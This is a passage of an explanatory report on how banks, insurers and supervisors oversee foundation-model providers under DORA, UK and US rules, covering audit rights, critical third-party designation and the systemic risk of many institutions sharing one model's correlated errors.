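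The official templates have entries for software as a service and for data analysis, but none for a foundation model and no field for its name or version. A supervisor could therefore see from the register that 40 banks depend on the same AI provider, but not whether they use the same model. A bank that adds the model's name and version to its own copy of the register can more easily tell whether a reported fault affects it.

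The Bank Policy Institute and the Institute of International Bankers want supervisors to recognise how little control a bank has over AI vendors and the companies behind them. Their argument is reasonable for training data and the provider's internal tests, but weaker for the register, because the vendor knows whose model it pays for and the bank can make disclosing this a condition of purchase.

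### When the model changes and nobody tells the bank

The EU's subcontracting rules require notice if the vendor changes its AI provider, but they do not clearly require it if the same provider releases a new version. The subcontractor and the service are formally the same, even if the model now turns down different people. The register would also stay the same, because the bank would have no new supplier or supported function to enter.

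The bank can close much of this gap through its contract. DORA requires performance targets for critical services and notice of developments that could affect them. A new version that misreads payslips can still meet targets for availability and response time, so the contract can also set a target error rate on a fixed set of test files. The vendor would then have to run those files after each update and tell the bank if the result is worse. The bank should record the version, the date of the change and the test results in its inventory of systems or models, where staff can compare them with the refusal rate.

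According to the two banking groups' letter, a Colorado law due to take effect on 1 January 2027 will put some of this duty on developers. Developers of technology that materially influences important decisions about people will have to notify the companies that use it of material changes. This requirement seems to fit the loan software vendor better than the AI provider, whose model has many other uses.

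### When staff use a general assistant

When a bank buys a general assistant for its employees, it records the contract in its register as an ICT service, probably one that supports no critical function. If loan officers then find that the assistant summarises applications well, it may be supporting lending decisions within a few months, although nobody has approved that use, the contract lacks the terms DORA requires and the register still describes an office tool. The bank needs to check the assistant's logs for such uses and either stop them or reclassify the service, record lending as a supported function and renegotiate the contract. SR 26-2 does not cover the assistant, but the British definition could once its output feeds into a decision.

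An employee who pastes an applicant's bank statements into a personal account on a public chatbot creates a worse problem, because the bank has no contract to list in its register. The bank is still responsible for the decision and may have disclosed the applicant's data unlawfully. It should record this as a possible data breach and find out why the employee preferred the personal account, since a ban is unlikely to work if the approved assistant cannot, for example, read scanned documents.

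## Can supervisors inspect the AI provider?

A supervisor can learn from a register that 40 banks depend on the same AI provider, but not whether that provider guards its systems well or tests a new version before releasing it. Finding that out requires questioning the provider and sometimes visiting it. A financial supervisor can do so if the bank's contract gives it the right, if a statute lets examiners inspect the work a supplier does for a bank, or if the authorities have designated the supplier as a critical third party. In December 2026 these powers covered the big cloud companies fairly well and the specialist model developers much less.

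### Audit rights in the contract

Under Article 30 of the EU's DORA, every supplier of ICT services must promise in its contract to cooperate fully with the bank's supervisor. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the bank, any auditor it appoints and the supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". The supplier may not use its own policies or its other contracts to obstruct these rights. Similarly, under the British PRA's SS2/21, a contract for material outsourcing should give the firm, its auditors and the regulators full access and audit rights.

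DORA also lets the two sides agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights. AI providers have a good claim to this exception because they process requests from thousands of customers on the same machines, and an auditor who opened the logs might read another bank's loan files.

Individual audits would overwhelm a popular provider. If 3,000 financial firms each sent two auditors for three days a year, the provider would host about 72 auditors every working day. Banks can therefore share an audit with other customers or use certificates and reports from outside auditors. Article 8 of a supplementary regulation, reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*, governs the clauses that secure these rights. For critical functions, a bank must check that a certificate covers the systems it depends on, and it may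 not rely on certificates alone indefinitely. European banks and insurers have jointly audited large cloud companies for years through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group.

The bank in the running example has a contract only with its software vendor. Before signing, the bank has to check that subcontractors behind a critical service will give it and its supervisor the same access as the vendor does. But the vendor is a small customer of the AI provider and can pass on only the rights it has. If the provider gives the vendor only an annual security report, the vendor can't deliver an on-site inspection, even if it has promised the bank one.

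### What the AI companies' terms grant

Microsoft and Google offer financial customers cloud terms that let the customer and its supervisor examine the service. A bank that buys an OpenAI model as part of Microsoft's cloud, or Gemini as part of Google's, can usually rely on those terms. It should still check which terms apply, because cloud companies also resell some models under the developer's own terms.

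OpenAI and Anthropic also sell directly to businesses, and their standard commercial terms have not given a bank's supervisor a general right to inspect them. The clearest audit right in their standard documents comes from the GDPR, which requires a company that processes personal data for a customer to let that customer audit it. The customer normally starts with reports from outside auditors and can ask for more only within limits on timing and scope. This right concerns data protection, so it would cover where the provider stores an applicant's payslip but probably not how accurately the model reads it. A bank that wants everything in Article 30 has to negotiate a financial-services addendum.

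Supervisors are trying to give banks more leverage over AI providers. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) describes a statement on the risks of the most advanced AI models, which the three EU financial authorities published on 31 July 2026. The statement places no new duties on AI companies. But Goodwin, a law firm that acts for technology suppliers, expects banks to ask these companies how they govern model development, and about their models' known limitations and ways of failing and their dependence on subcontractors. It also advises suppliers to learn where their customers' regulatory duties end, which suggests that some will refuse requests that go beyond those duties.

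A supervisor can also question the bank. Constantin (2026), in *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks*, reported that regulators asked about AI agents, models built in China and plans for recovering from a cyberattack. If a bank runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers, it generally has no contractual right to audit the developer, so the supervisor has to rely on the bank's own tests.

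An AI company may refuse these clauses. A bank must not sign a contract for a critical function without them, and DORA also requires that the bank be able to end a contract that prevents its supervisor from supervising the bank effectively. These rules give a large bank a useful bargaining position, but a small bank will more likely buy through a cloud company.

### How American examiners follow the work

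Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, an American bank's federal supervisor may examine certain services that an outside provider performs for the bank as if the bank were performing them on its own premises, whatever the contract says. The bank must notify the supervisor of the arrangement within 30 days. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond had visited an Amazon cloud facility in Virginia.

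The Act dates from a time when banks hired other companies to sort cheques, and it lists that work along with calculating interest, preparing statements, and other clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical or similar functions. A model that reads payslips does clerical work, and a scorecard is statistical, but recommending that the bank refuse an application is less obviously similar to bookkeeping. An AI provider that sells access to a software vendor could also argue that it performs no service for the bank. The Act covers services that a bank obtains "by contract or otherwise", which supports the supervisors' authority to inspect the provider. Even so, they may examine only work done for banks, so the training of a model meant for all customers might fall outside that authority.

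The National Credit Union Administration, which supervises credit unions (member-owned lenders), lacks the power to inspect outside vendors. Congress granted that power in 1998, amid fears about the year 2000 computer bug, and let it lapse at the end of 2001. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has repeatedly asked lawmakers to restore it, including in a May 2025 report on AI in financial services. If the loan software vendor served only credit unions, credit union examiners would need its permission to visit.

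In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet the safety of AI models with input from the industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The headline compares it to FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a regulator could examine a model developer directly, whoever its customers were. But its safety checks would not establish whether a model performs a particular task correctly, such as reading payslips.

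### Insurers' model vendors

State insurance regulators mostly approach AI vendors through the insurer. In its 2023 model bulletin on AI, which about half the states have adopted, the NAIC expects insurers' contracts with AI vendors to include audit rights and require cooperation with regulators' inquiries, where such terms are appropriate and available. A vendor can make these terms unavailable by refusing them to every customer, so the expectation is weakest for vendors with the most bargaining power.

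The NAIC has therefore been working on a framework for companies that sell data and models to insurers. The main idea is that vendors would register with state regulators, who could then question them directly instead of going through each customer. There is a precedent, since states already license and examine the organisations that collect insurers' claims data and calculate expected losses. A company that sells the same pricing model to 50 insurers would fit this scheme easily, but a foundation model developer would fit less well because it sells a general tool that someone else turns into an insurance product.

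Registration would help the health insurer in the running example only if it covered claims as well as pricing. Otherwise, regulators could question the vendor that helped set a patient's premium, but they would have to ask the insurer why a program recommended 12 sessions of physiotherapy.

### How the EU designates a provider

The EBA, EIOPA and their counterpart for securities markets, ESMA, together known as the European Supervisory Authorities, decide which suppliers are critical. DORA requires them to consider:

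- how badly a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, given the number and total assets of its customers
- how important those customers are to the financial system
- how far firms depend on the supplier for critical or important functions, directly or through subcontractors
- how hard it would be to replace the supplier or move data and work elsewhere

An AI company could be designated without a contract with any bank, because indirect dependence counts. In practice, the process starts from the registers that firms keep, as the European Supervisory Authorities (2025) explained when they announced their first designations. An AI provider will therefore look less important than it is if banks still classify its assistant as an office tool after loan officers have begun to rely on it.

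The European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, data centre operators such as Equinix, telephone companies such as Orange, and consultancies such as Accenture, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Microsoft also sell foundation models, so overseers can examine the service through which a bank uses Gemini in Google's cloud. If a bank uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud, overseers can examine Amazon's hosting but have no designated company to question about the model itself.

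One of the three authorities becomes the lead overseer of each provider. It can require documents, question representatives, examine records, and enter and seal business premises. If the provider does not comply, the overseer must impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months. A company with annual turnover of 36.5 billion euros would pay up to 1 million euros a day, or about 182 million in total. That is half a percent of a year's turnover, which a company determined to protect its secrets might decide to pay.

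The penalty applies to a provider that blocks an inspection or withholds information, but not to one that cooperates and then rejects the recommendations. The provider has 60 days to accept a recommendation or explain why it won't, and the overseer can publish a refusal. As a last resort, national supervisors can make banks suspend or end their use of the service. Supervisors will be reluctant to do this because the banks would have to find a replacement.

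### Inspections outside Europe

Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud companies could remain limited even though the list included some EU subsidiaries. Under DORA, financial firms may use a designated provider from outside the EU only if it has an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. The overseer deals with the subsidiary first and may use its powers outside the EU only if that proves insufficient.

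An inspection outside the EU needs the provider's consent, and the foreign authority must not object. Even then, the overseer has fewer powers than it does inside the EU. It can examine records and enter the premises, but it cannot seal the premises or summon the company's representatives to explain themselves. If it cannot inspect, it must work from the information it has and record the consequences of not inspecting.

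These limits would affect a company like OpenAI or Anthropic more than a cloud company like Amazon, which runs European data centres that inspectors can visit under their full powers. An American AI developer may sign its contracts and handle complaints in Dublin, but most of the people who train the model and decide when to release it work in California. The overseer could still demand documents and threaten a penalty, but it would depend heavily on the company's willingness to explain the documents.

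### Will the list include AI developers?

At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, EU officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria in future but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also reports that this could eventually happen.

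Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, according to Business Quarter. DORA lets a provider apply for designation, and the authorities must decide within six months, so a developer that applied in December could have an answer by June 2027. Designation could spare the developer audits by many customers, because one team of overseers would inspect it instead. It may also reassure banks that are hesitating to buy, although it is not meant as an endorsement.

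### The British version

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee demanded that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The British designation regime had been in force for a year, but nobody had used it. The committee also accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, rejected that description on behalf of the Bank of England. She wrote that the Treasury could designate an AI provider if a failure of its service would threaten financial stability. But the evidence, she wrote, suggested that firms were not yet using generative or agentic AI in ways that posed such a risk. She expected the risk to grow, possibly fast.

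In its reply, the Treasury promised first decisions during 2026 but did not say which companies they would cover, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026). In July it designated entities of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties. These included the cloud companies the committee had wanted, but no specialist AI developer. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the decision and said the government might at some point need to consider particular AI firms, the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports. In November the Treasury added five more suppliers, including the asset manager BlackRock and the data company Bloomberg, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026).

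The British regime can cover any kind of supplier, whereas DORA covers only ICT. The Treasury designates suppliers, usually on the regulators' advice. It designates particular legal entities, whereas the authorities under DORA consider the services of the whole group. For example, it chose Google Cloud EMEA Limited, which sells Google's cloud services but is not the laboratory that develops Gemini. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee the designated suppliers. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says that they oversee only the resilience of a supplier's services to financial firms, and that designation is not a licence.

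According to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026), regulators can publicly censure a supplier, attach conditions to its services or bar it from serving financial firms. A ban would have the same drawback as DORA's last resort, because it would cut off the customers the regime is supposed to protect.

Breeden's argument about current risk was reasonable in April, but it depends on knowing what firms use. From 18 March 2027 British firms must report their important suppliers to regulators every year, and Morrison Foerster expects the reports to help identify future designations. Until then the authorities have less complete data than their EU counterparts. HSF Kramer notes that the Mills Review predicts much critical financial infrastructure will run on AI by 2030. The Treasury has said it intends to designate only a few suppliers.

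### What an inspector could find out

Auditors have decades of experience with security and continuity. They can check who has access to a server, hire testers to attack it, and watch a company restore its service from a backup. DORA's list of what a lead overseer must assess mostly covers such matters, including the physical security of data centres and the reporting of incidents. It also mentions the "quality" of services, which might allow an overseer to ask whether a model has become less accurate.

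The bank in the running example would have other questions too.

| The bank's question | Can an inspection of the AI provider answer it? |
|---|---|
| Could an attacker steal our applicants' documents? | Largely, through security tests and access records |
| Would the service survive the loss of a data centre? | Largely, through a recovery exercise |
| Did the model change in March, and what tests did the provider run first? | Yes, if the provider keeps proper records |
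| Does the new version misread more of our payslips? | Only partly, because the provider does not have our test files |
| Why did the software recommend refusing this applicant? | Mostly not |

Reading a foundation model's source code would do little to explain a particular refusal, because the code contains no written criteria for the decision. Researchers can trace some of a model's internal steps, but auditors have no accepted method for using such a trace to reach a finding about one refusal. Inspecting the AI provider also wouldn't reveal the whole cause, because the vendor's standing instructions and the bank's own cut-off contribute to the result.

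A supervisor can test how an AI system behaves without knowing why it behaves that way. Suppose the supervisor takes 2,000 loan files, changes only the applicant's first name from a man's to a woman's, and runs both versions through the bank's software. If the recommendation never changes, the true rate of change is probably below 3 in 2,000, or 0.15%. Among a million similar applicants, the result could still depend on the name for up to 1,500 people, so the supervisor might want a larger sample. The supervisor needs the bank's or the vendor's help to run this test, but it doesn't need to enter the AI provider's offices.

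### Authorities that can examine the model or the data

Under the AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies, or to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access through the interface that customers use or by other technical means, including the source code, and it can appoint independent experts. From August 2026 it can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 3% maximum is about six times the most that DORA's daily penalties can total.

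In the AI Act, "systemic risk" means large-scale harm from the most capable models, for example through cyberattacks, whereas bank supervisors use the term for threats to the financial system. The Commission would check the developer's documentation, safety tests and security. It has no particular reason to test the model on payslips, though unreliable developer records would worry bank supervisors too. The Act also requires developers to tell companies that build on their models what the models can and can't do, and the bank could ask its vendor for that information today.

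Data protection authorities can require information from any company that processes personal data on someone's behalf, and can enter its premises. These powers cover the city office's supplier as well as the bank's and the insurer's. They matter most for the city, because DORA and the British regime protect the financial system and no financial supervisor oversees a benefits office.

### Would direct oversight make banks careless?

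Supporters of direct oversight can point out that banks are often poorly placed to check their AI suppliers. Many firms admit they only partly understand the AI they use, and a bank with 300 employees will not persuade a global AI company to open its records. A supervisor acting for thousands of customers has a much better chance, and would examine the provider once instead of leaving each bank to send the same questionnaire.

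A bank that knows officials inspect its AI provider may assume the provider is safe and cut its own testing, even though the officials never looked at the bank's loans. The British Treasury has tried to prevent this. In a letter to the committee, quoted by HSF Kramer, it wrote that designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a service and does not reduce firms' responsibilities.

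Suppliers may also cite designation to refuse a customer's audit, saying that officials already inspect them. Neither regime justifies this refusal, because the bank's duties and contract rights still apply. But a small bank may accept it anyway, and would then lose its own access and depend on inspections whose full results it may never see.

The EU's overseers cannot do the banks' checking for them. Their job is to assess how 19 companies, including some of the largest in the world, manage the risks they pose to financial firms. National supervisors lend staff to the inspection teams, but the teams are not responsible for testing one vendor's loan software at one bank.

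These objections are stronger against relying on oversight than against having it. Under DORA, national supervisors must tell the firms concerned about the risks identified in the overseer's recommendations, and each firm must take those risks into account. If the overseer found that an AI provider released new versions without adequate testing, the bank would have to respond, for instance by running its own payslip test before every update. A supervisor who suspected that a bank was relying on the overseer could ask to see the results of the bank's latest test.

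## What changes when one AI provider serves many institutions?

A bank that tests its loan software before every update learns how often the software misjudges the bank's own applicants, but not whether competitors using the same model reject the same people or whether all the lenders would lose the service at once.

Joint outages and correlated judgement are separate dangers with different remedies. In a joint outage, many institutions lose a function at once. With correlated judgement, the service works and each institution formally makes its own decisions, but they all repeat the same mistakes. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, industry members convened by the Bank and the FCA draw a similar distinction. Disruption from an outage could spread within minutes, whereas correlated errors could build up slowly and become apparent only when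 someone compares firms.

### How much British firms depend on outside AI

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the FCA and published on 26 October, gives the best recent figures. According to DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, and 105 completed the full version, which asked about AI agents in detail. About 86% of respondents used AI, compared with 75% in 2024. The regulators cautioned against comparing the two years closely, because the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed. They also presented the results as evidence only about the firms that took part.

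Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. The shares below add up to more than 100% because a firm can run agents at several levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the agent does | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Informs or advises a person who decides | 80% |
| Action within rules | Carries out actions that fixed rules allow | 46% |
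| Conditional autonomy | Acts, but needs a person's approval for certain steps | 22% |
| Broad autonomy | Starts and completes actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

Two per cent of the 105 firms is about two firms. Even including plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Few had formally let an agent decide anything important.

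UK financial firms came to depend more on outside suppliers for AI. Third-party systems made up 39% of all the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, up from 35%. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, adds that highly material systems fell from 16% of the total to about 7%, although their number grew. Out of every 1,000 systems, about 37 were therefore both highly material and supplied by third parties, down from 56 in 2024. Firms have added many minor tools, and they now buy more than half of the important ones. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems, so a few heavy users strongly influence the overall third-party share.

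77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of systems they had built themselves, against 24% for third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on contracts and the vendor's assurances, and more than half had difficulty applying the principles of model risk management to vendors' models. The vendor's assurances may be sound, but if 40 banks accept the same security certificate, they are all relying on a single check.

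The three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79% of such relationships reported by firms. The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that the top three model providers made up 44% of all those named, up from 18% in 2022. These figures measure how often firms name a supplier, so a bank that uses a model for meeting notes counts as much as one that uses it for every loan. The shares are therefore a poor guide to how many decisions depend on each supplier.

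A vendor can change many firms' systems at once. If it updates its product automatically, 40 banks may get the new version overnight. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) for October listed disruption from model updates among five areas of risk. According to the minutes for February 2026, members discussed how little control firms may have over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice, and identified this as a possible source of correlated risk.

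### When everyone loses the service at once

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, many of which had to be repaired by hand. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, give this as an example of what can happen when a critical service has very few suppliers. They wrote it for the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud business in Virginia disrupted Lloyds, Halifax, Bank of Scotland and the British tax authority on the same day.

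A shared provider can make each institution's service more reliable and still make the whole system more fragile. Suppose ten banks each run their own system, which fails for ten hours a year at a random time. If they all move to a provider that fails for only four hours a year, each bank has less downtime. But when the systems were separate, a customer whose bank was down could go to one of the other nine. Now there are four hours a year when nobody can get a decision from any of them. For loans this is a nuisance, but for payments or fraud checks it could quickly become serious.

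An outage that hits many banks at once can also defeat backup plans that would work for a single bank. Suppose provider A handles 60% of the sector's requests, and B and C handle the other 40%. If A fails, B and C would need to take two and a half times their normal load. Each bank may have successfully tested a plan to move to B, but one bank switching on a quiet Sunday adds almost nothing to B's traffic. At the February meeting, members of the industry group raised the related concern that few companies provide computing capacity, which could limit how firms respond to disruption.

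A provider may also stop the service deliberately. UK Finance, the British banking trade association, summarises the Bank's concern that several firms could lose a service at once if attackers breached a shared supplier or if that supplier shut the service down as a precaution. Such a shutdown might be the right decision for the provider but still leave, for example, 40 banks without their loan software.

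### Ten lenders and one applicant

Institutions notice an outage within minutes, but an error they share can continue for years. Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants who would have repaid. If the lenders' errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten would refuse a given one of these applicants is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use one model that always errs on the same applicants, the chance is one in ten. In general, for *n* lenders with error rate *e*, the chance is *e*ⁿ if their errors are unrelated and *e* if they are identical.

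| | Unrelated errors | Half of errors shared | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lender wrongly refuses | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Three lenders all refuse a sound applicant | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 |
| Ten lenders all refuse a sound applicant | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 |

In the middle column, a fault in the shared model makes every lender reject the same 5% of sound applicants, and each lender's own errors raise the share it wrongly rejects to 10%. Applying to more lenders does not help those 5%.

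When lenders share one AI model, their errors can fall on the same people even if the total number of errors stays the same. Suppose 100,000 creditworthy applicants each apply to ten lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 10% of them, making 100,000 wrong refusals in total. If the lenders' errors are unrelated, about 65% of the applicants receive at least one wrong refusal, but practically all of them still get a loan. If the lenders share one model, the same 10,000 people are refused by all ten. A supervisor who examined each lender separately would find a 10% error rate in both cases and could not tell them apart.

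The two extremes exaggerate the difference. Lenders never made unrelated errors, because they bought reports from the same credit agencies and their loan officers often shared the same prejudices. Some applicants are also harder to judge than others. Suppose each lender wrongly refuses 42% of the fifth of sound applicants who are hardest to judge, such as people with irregular incomes, and 2% of the rest. The average is still 10%, but the chance that all ten lenders refuse a sound applicant picked at random is about 1 in 29,000, even if they use separate methods.

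Errors from a shared model may also be less uniform than assumed in the last column. Each lender adds its own cut-off and instructions, and a language model can give different answers to the same question. Errors from this randomness will differ between lenders, but errors from training, such as a tendency to misread a certain kind of payslip, will mostly recur across them.

If the shared model in the running example reads someone's documents badly, perhaps because they are handwritten or from abroad, that person could lose a loan, a medical claim and a benefit within a few months because of the same fault. Each institution would have made its own decision under its own rules, without delegating anything to the others, and could show a supervisor or court that it had done so.

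### What researchers have measured

Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture. The term comes from farming, where a single pest can destroy a field planted with only one crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a common algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's judgement. The first firm hires the top candidate on its list, and the second hires the best remaining candidate on its own list.

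When two firms hire from the same pool and rank candidates with the same algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the runner-up on the same list. If each firm ranks the candidates itself, the second firm's list is independent and may put a strong candidate at the top whom the first firm underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that under some conditions each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but the two together hire worse people than if both had relied on their own less accurate judgement. The market would not correct this, because neither firm gains by switching back. The proof shows that this can happen but not how often it does, and it depends on the firms competing to hire one candidate each. A bank can lend to thousands of people, so in lending the harm falls mainly on applicants whom every bank refuses.

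*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring that harm by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share one would expect if the errors were unrelated. If two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of sound applicants, one would expect 1% to be refused by both. If 4% are, the ratio is 4. In tests on datasets used in fairness research, training models on the same data reliably raised this ratio, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for racial or other groups. Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results, which depended heavily on how the researchers adapted it to each task. This suggests that two vendors who build differently on the same model need not refuse the same people.

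*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning* (Toups, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial text, image and speech systems on 11 datasets and found some people whose cases every available system misclassified. When the systems improved, this group rarely shrank much. Most of the gains went to people whom at least one other system had already classified correctly.

A bank may make the same errors as its competitors even if it uses a different AI provider. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third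 of the time. Models with the same developer or a similar design made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Struber, Auzina and colleagues (2025) compared models' mistakes, after allowing for accuracy, and found that the mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable. Models that graded other models' answers also favoured models similar to themselves. A bank that uses a second model to check the first model's recommendations may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

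Both findings rest largely on multiple-choice tests, which differ from loan files. Some of the agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two good models that both choose the right answer would then both be marked wrong, making the best models look more alike than they are. But the correlation also appeared in screening job applications, which is closer to lending. So using a different provider probably protects a bank well against a joint outage but only partly against correlated judgement.

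### When firms act on the same advice

Correlated refusals mostly hurt applicants, but in financial markets, firms that act alike also hurt one another. If one fund in ten sells a bond on a model's advice, the other nine can buy it. If all ten get the same advice, nobody buys until the price has fallen far, and the fall may trigger further sales. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warns that AI-based trading could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress.

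Cecchetti and colleagues rank the difficulty of monitoring AI first among the features of AI that could worsen systemic risk in finance, followed by concentration among providers and model uniformity. They point out that a flaw in a widely used model, or a corrupt data update, could make many institutions fail together in a way that ordinary stress tests capture poorly. Those tests rely partly on tables of how much banks owe each other, which record a zero for two banks that have never lent to each other, even if both use the same model to approve loans.

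According to the report, institutions already managed risk in similar ways before AI. Risk managers learned the same theory from the same textbooks, and the four largest suppliers of risk management systems had more than half the market. The report expects AI to make this herding worse. Its proposed remedies include changes to capital and liquidity requirements, stronger circuit breakers (which halt trading when prices move too fast), and rules that make AI providers and users bear some of the losses. It also warns that freely available models could reduce concentration but escape oversight.

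*Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), published by the European Central Bank (ECB) on 18 November 2026, draws on surveys and evidence from banks and investment funds. It finds that institutions using the same AI technology could face shared risks even if they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Banks and funds are also exposed through the companies they finance, whose businesses AI is changing. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), in which the paper appeared, adds that relying heavily on a few outside providers amplifies operational risk.

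The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, argues that advances in AI are making cyber and operational risks more prominent and connecting firms more deeply through common technologies and providers. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee is concerned that many AI agents responding to similar information could move deposits and investments faster than banks and regulators can react, even if each agent does exactly what its owner intended. The committee considered the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited, which fits the October survey. The Bank is studying the problem in Project Logos, in which AI agents manage portfolios in a simulated market.

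These warnings describe how a crisis could happen, but there is little evidence that one is building up. None of the three institutions has published how many credit decisions or trades depend on a particular model. The ECB paper calls for better data on the use of AI and stronger oversight of critical providers.

### Could a shared model be safer?

Sharing one AI provider could reduce some risks. A large provider can afford better security engineers than a bank with 300 employees, and it can correct a fault for every customer at once. The industry may also have overestimated the risk of herding. Researchers at the ECB and national central banks compared simulated markets whose agents learned by trial and error with markets whose agents ran on language models. Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* reports that the language-model agents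 were less coordinated but more unpredictable. Less coordination would make a rush to sell less likely, but unpredictable trading would also concern supervisors.

The strongest argument for a shared model is accuracy. Suppose it wrongly refuses 2% of sound applicants, while each lender's own method, unrelated to the others, wrongly refuses 10%. Whether applicants benefit depends on how many lenders they try.

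| Lenders the applicant tries | No loan, separate methods (10% error) | No loan, shared model (2% error) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 2% |
| Two | 1% | 2% |
| Three | 0.1% | 2% |

With the shared model, people who give up after one refusal are a fifth as likely to end up without a loan. People who keep applying do worse, and those who try up to three lenders are 20 times as likely to end up without one. Real lenders' errors overlap, so the advantage of separate methods would be somewhat smaller. Even so, to judge whether the shared model is an improvement, a supervisor would need to find out whether applicants keep trying after a refusal, which no test of the model can show.

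The city office's claimants cannot apply to another city, so a more accurate model is better for them even if every city in the country uses it. Their second chance is the appeal. If the appeals office summarises the file with the same model that misread it, the claimant may lose that chance, so a city should have a person reread the original documents for each appeal. The insurer's patient is in a similar position, since few people can change health insurer in the middle of a treatment.

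### Who measures the total?

The law makes each institution responsible for its own decisions, but none responsible for their combined effect. A bank must keep its error rate acceptable, treat its applicants fairly and plan for the loss of a supplier. Ten banks can each meet these duties and still all refuse the same people.

Article 29 of DORA, which requires EU financial firms to assess concentration risk, has the same limit. The assessment takes place before the firm signs a contract for ICT services that support a critical or important function. The firm has to consider:

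- whether the supplier would be hard to replace
- whether it would have several such contracts with the same supplier, or with closely connected ones
- the benefits and costs of alternatives, such as using different suppliers
- the risks of subcontracting, especially to companies outside the EU, and whether a long chain would prevent the firm from monitoring the work or its supervisor from supervising it

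The article's heading limits the assessment to the individual firm. The bank in the running example would ask how much it depends on the AI provider behind its loan software. It would not have to ask how many other lenders use that provider, and it would have no reliable way to find out. If it has one contract, an easily replaceable vendor and a sensible alternative, it can pass, and so can 3,000 others that depend on the same model.

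DORA defines concentration risk more broadly, to include dangers to the EU's financial stability, and it covers a supplier's "unavailability, failure or other type of shortfall". A model that is always available but misjudges the same people everywhere might count as a shortfall. But the questions in Article 29 are about replacing the supplier and monitoring its work, so a bank could answer all of them without considering correlated judgement.

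Only the authorities can combine the firms' answers. They collect the registers of contracts used in designating critical suppliers, and one of the Basel Committee's 2025 principles is that supervisors should look for systemic risk from concentration among suppliers. The registers show which firms would stop working at the same time if a shared provider failed, but not which firms make the same mistakes, because banks may use the same provider differently and banks with different providers may still make the same ones.

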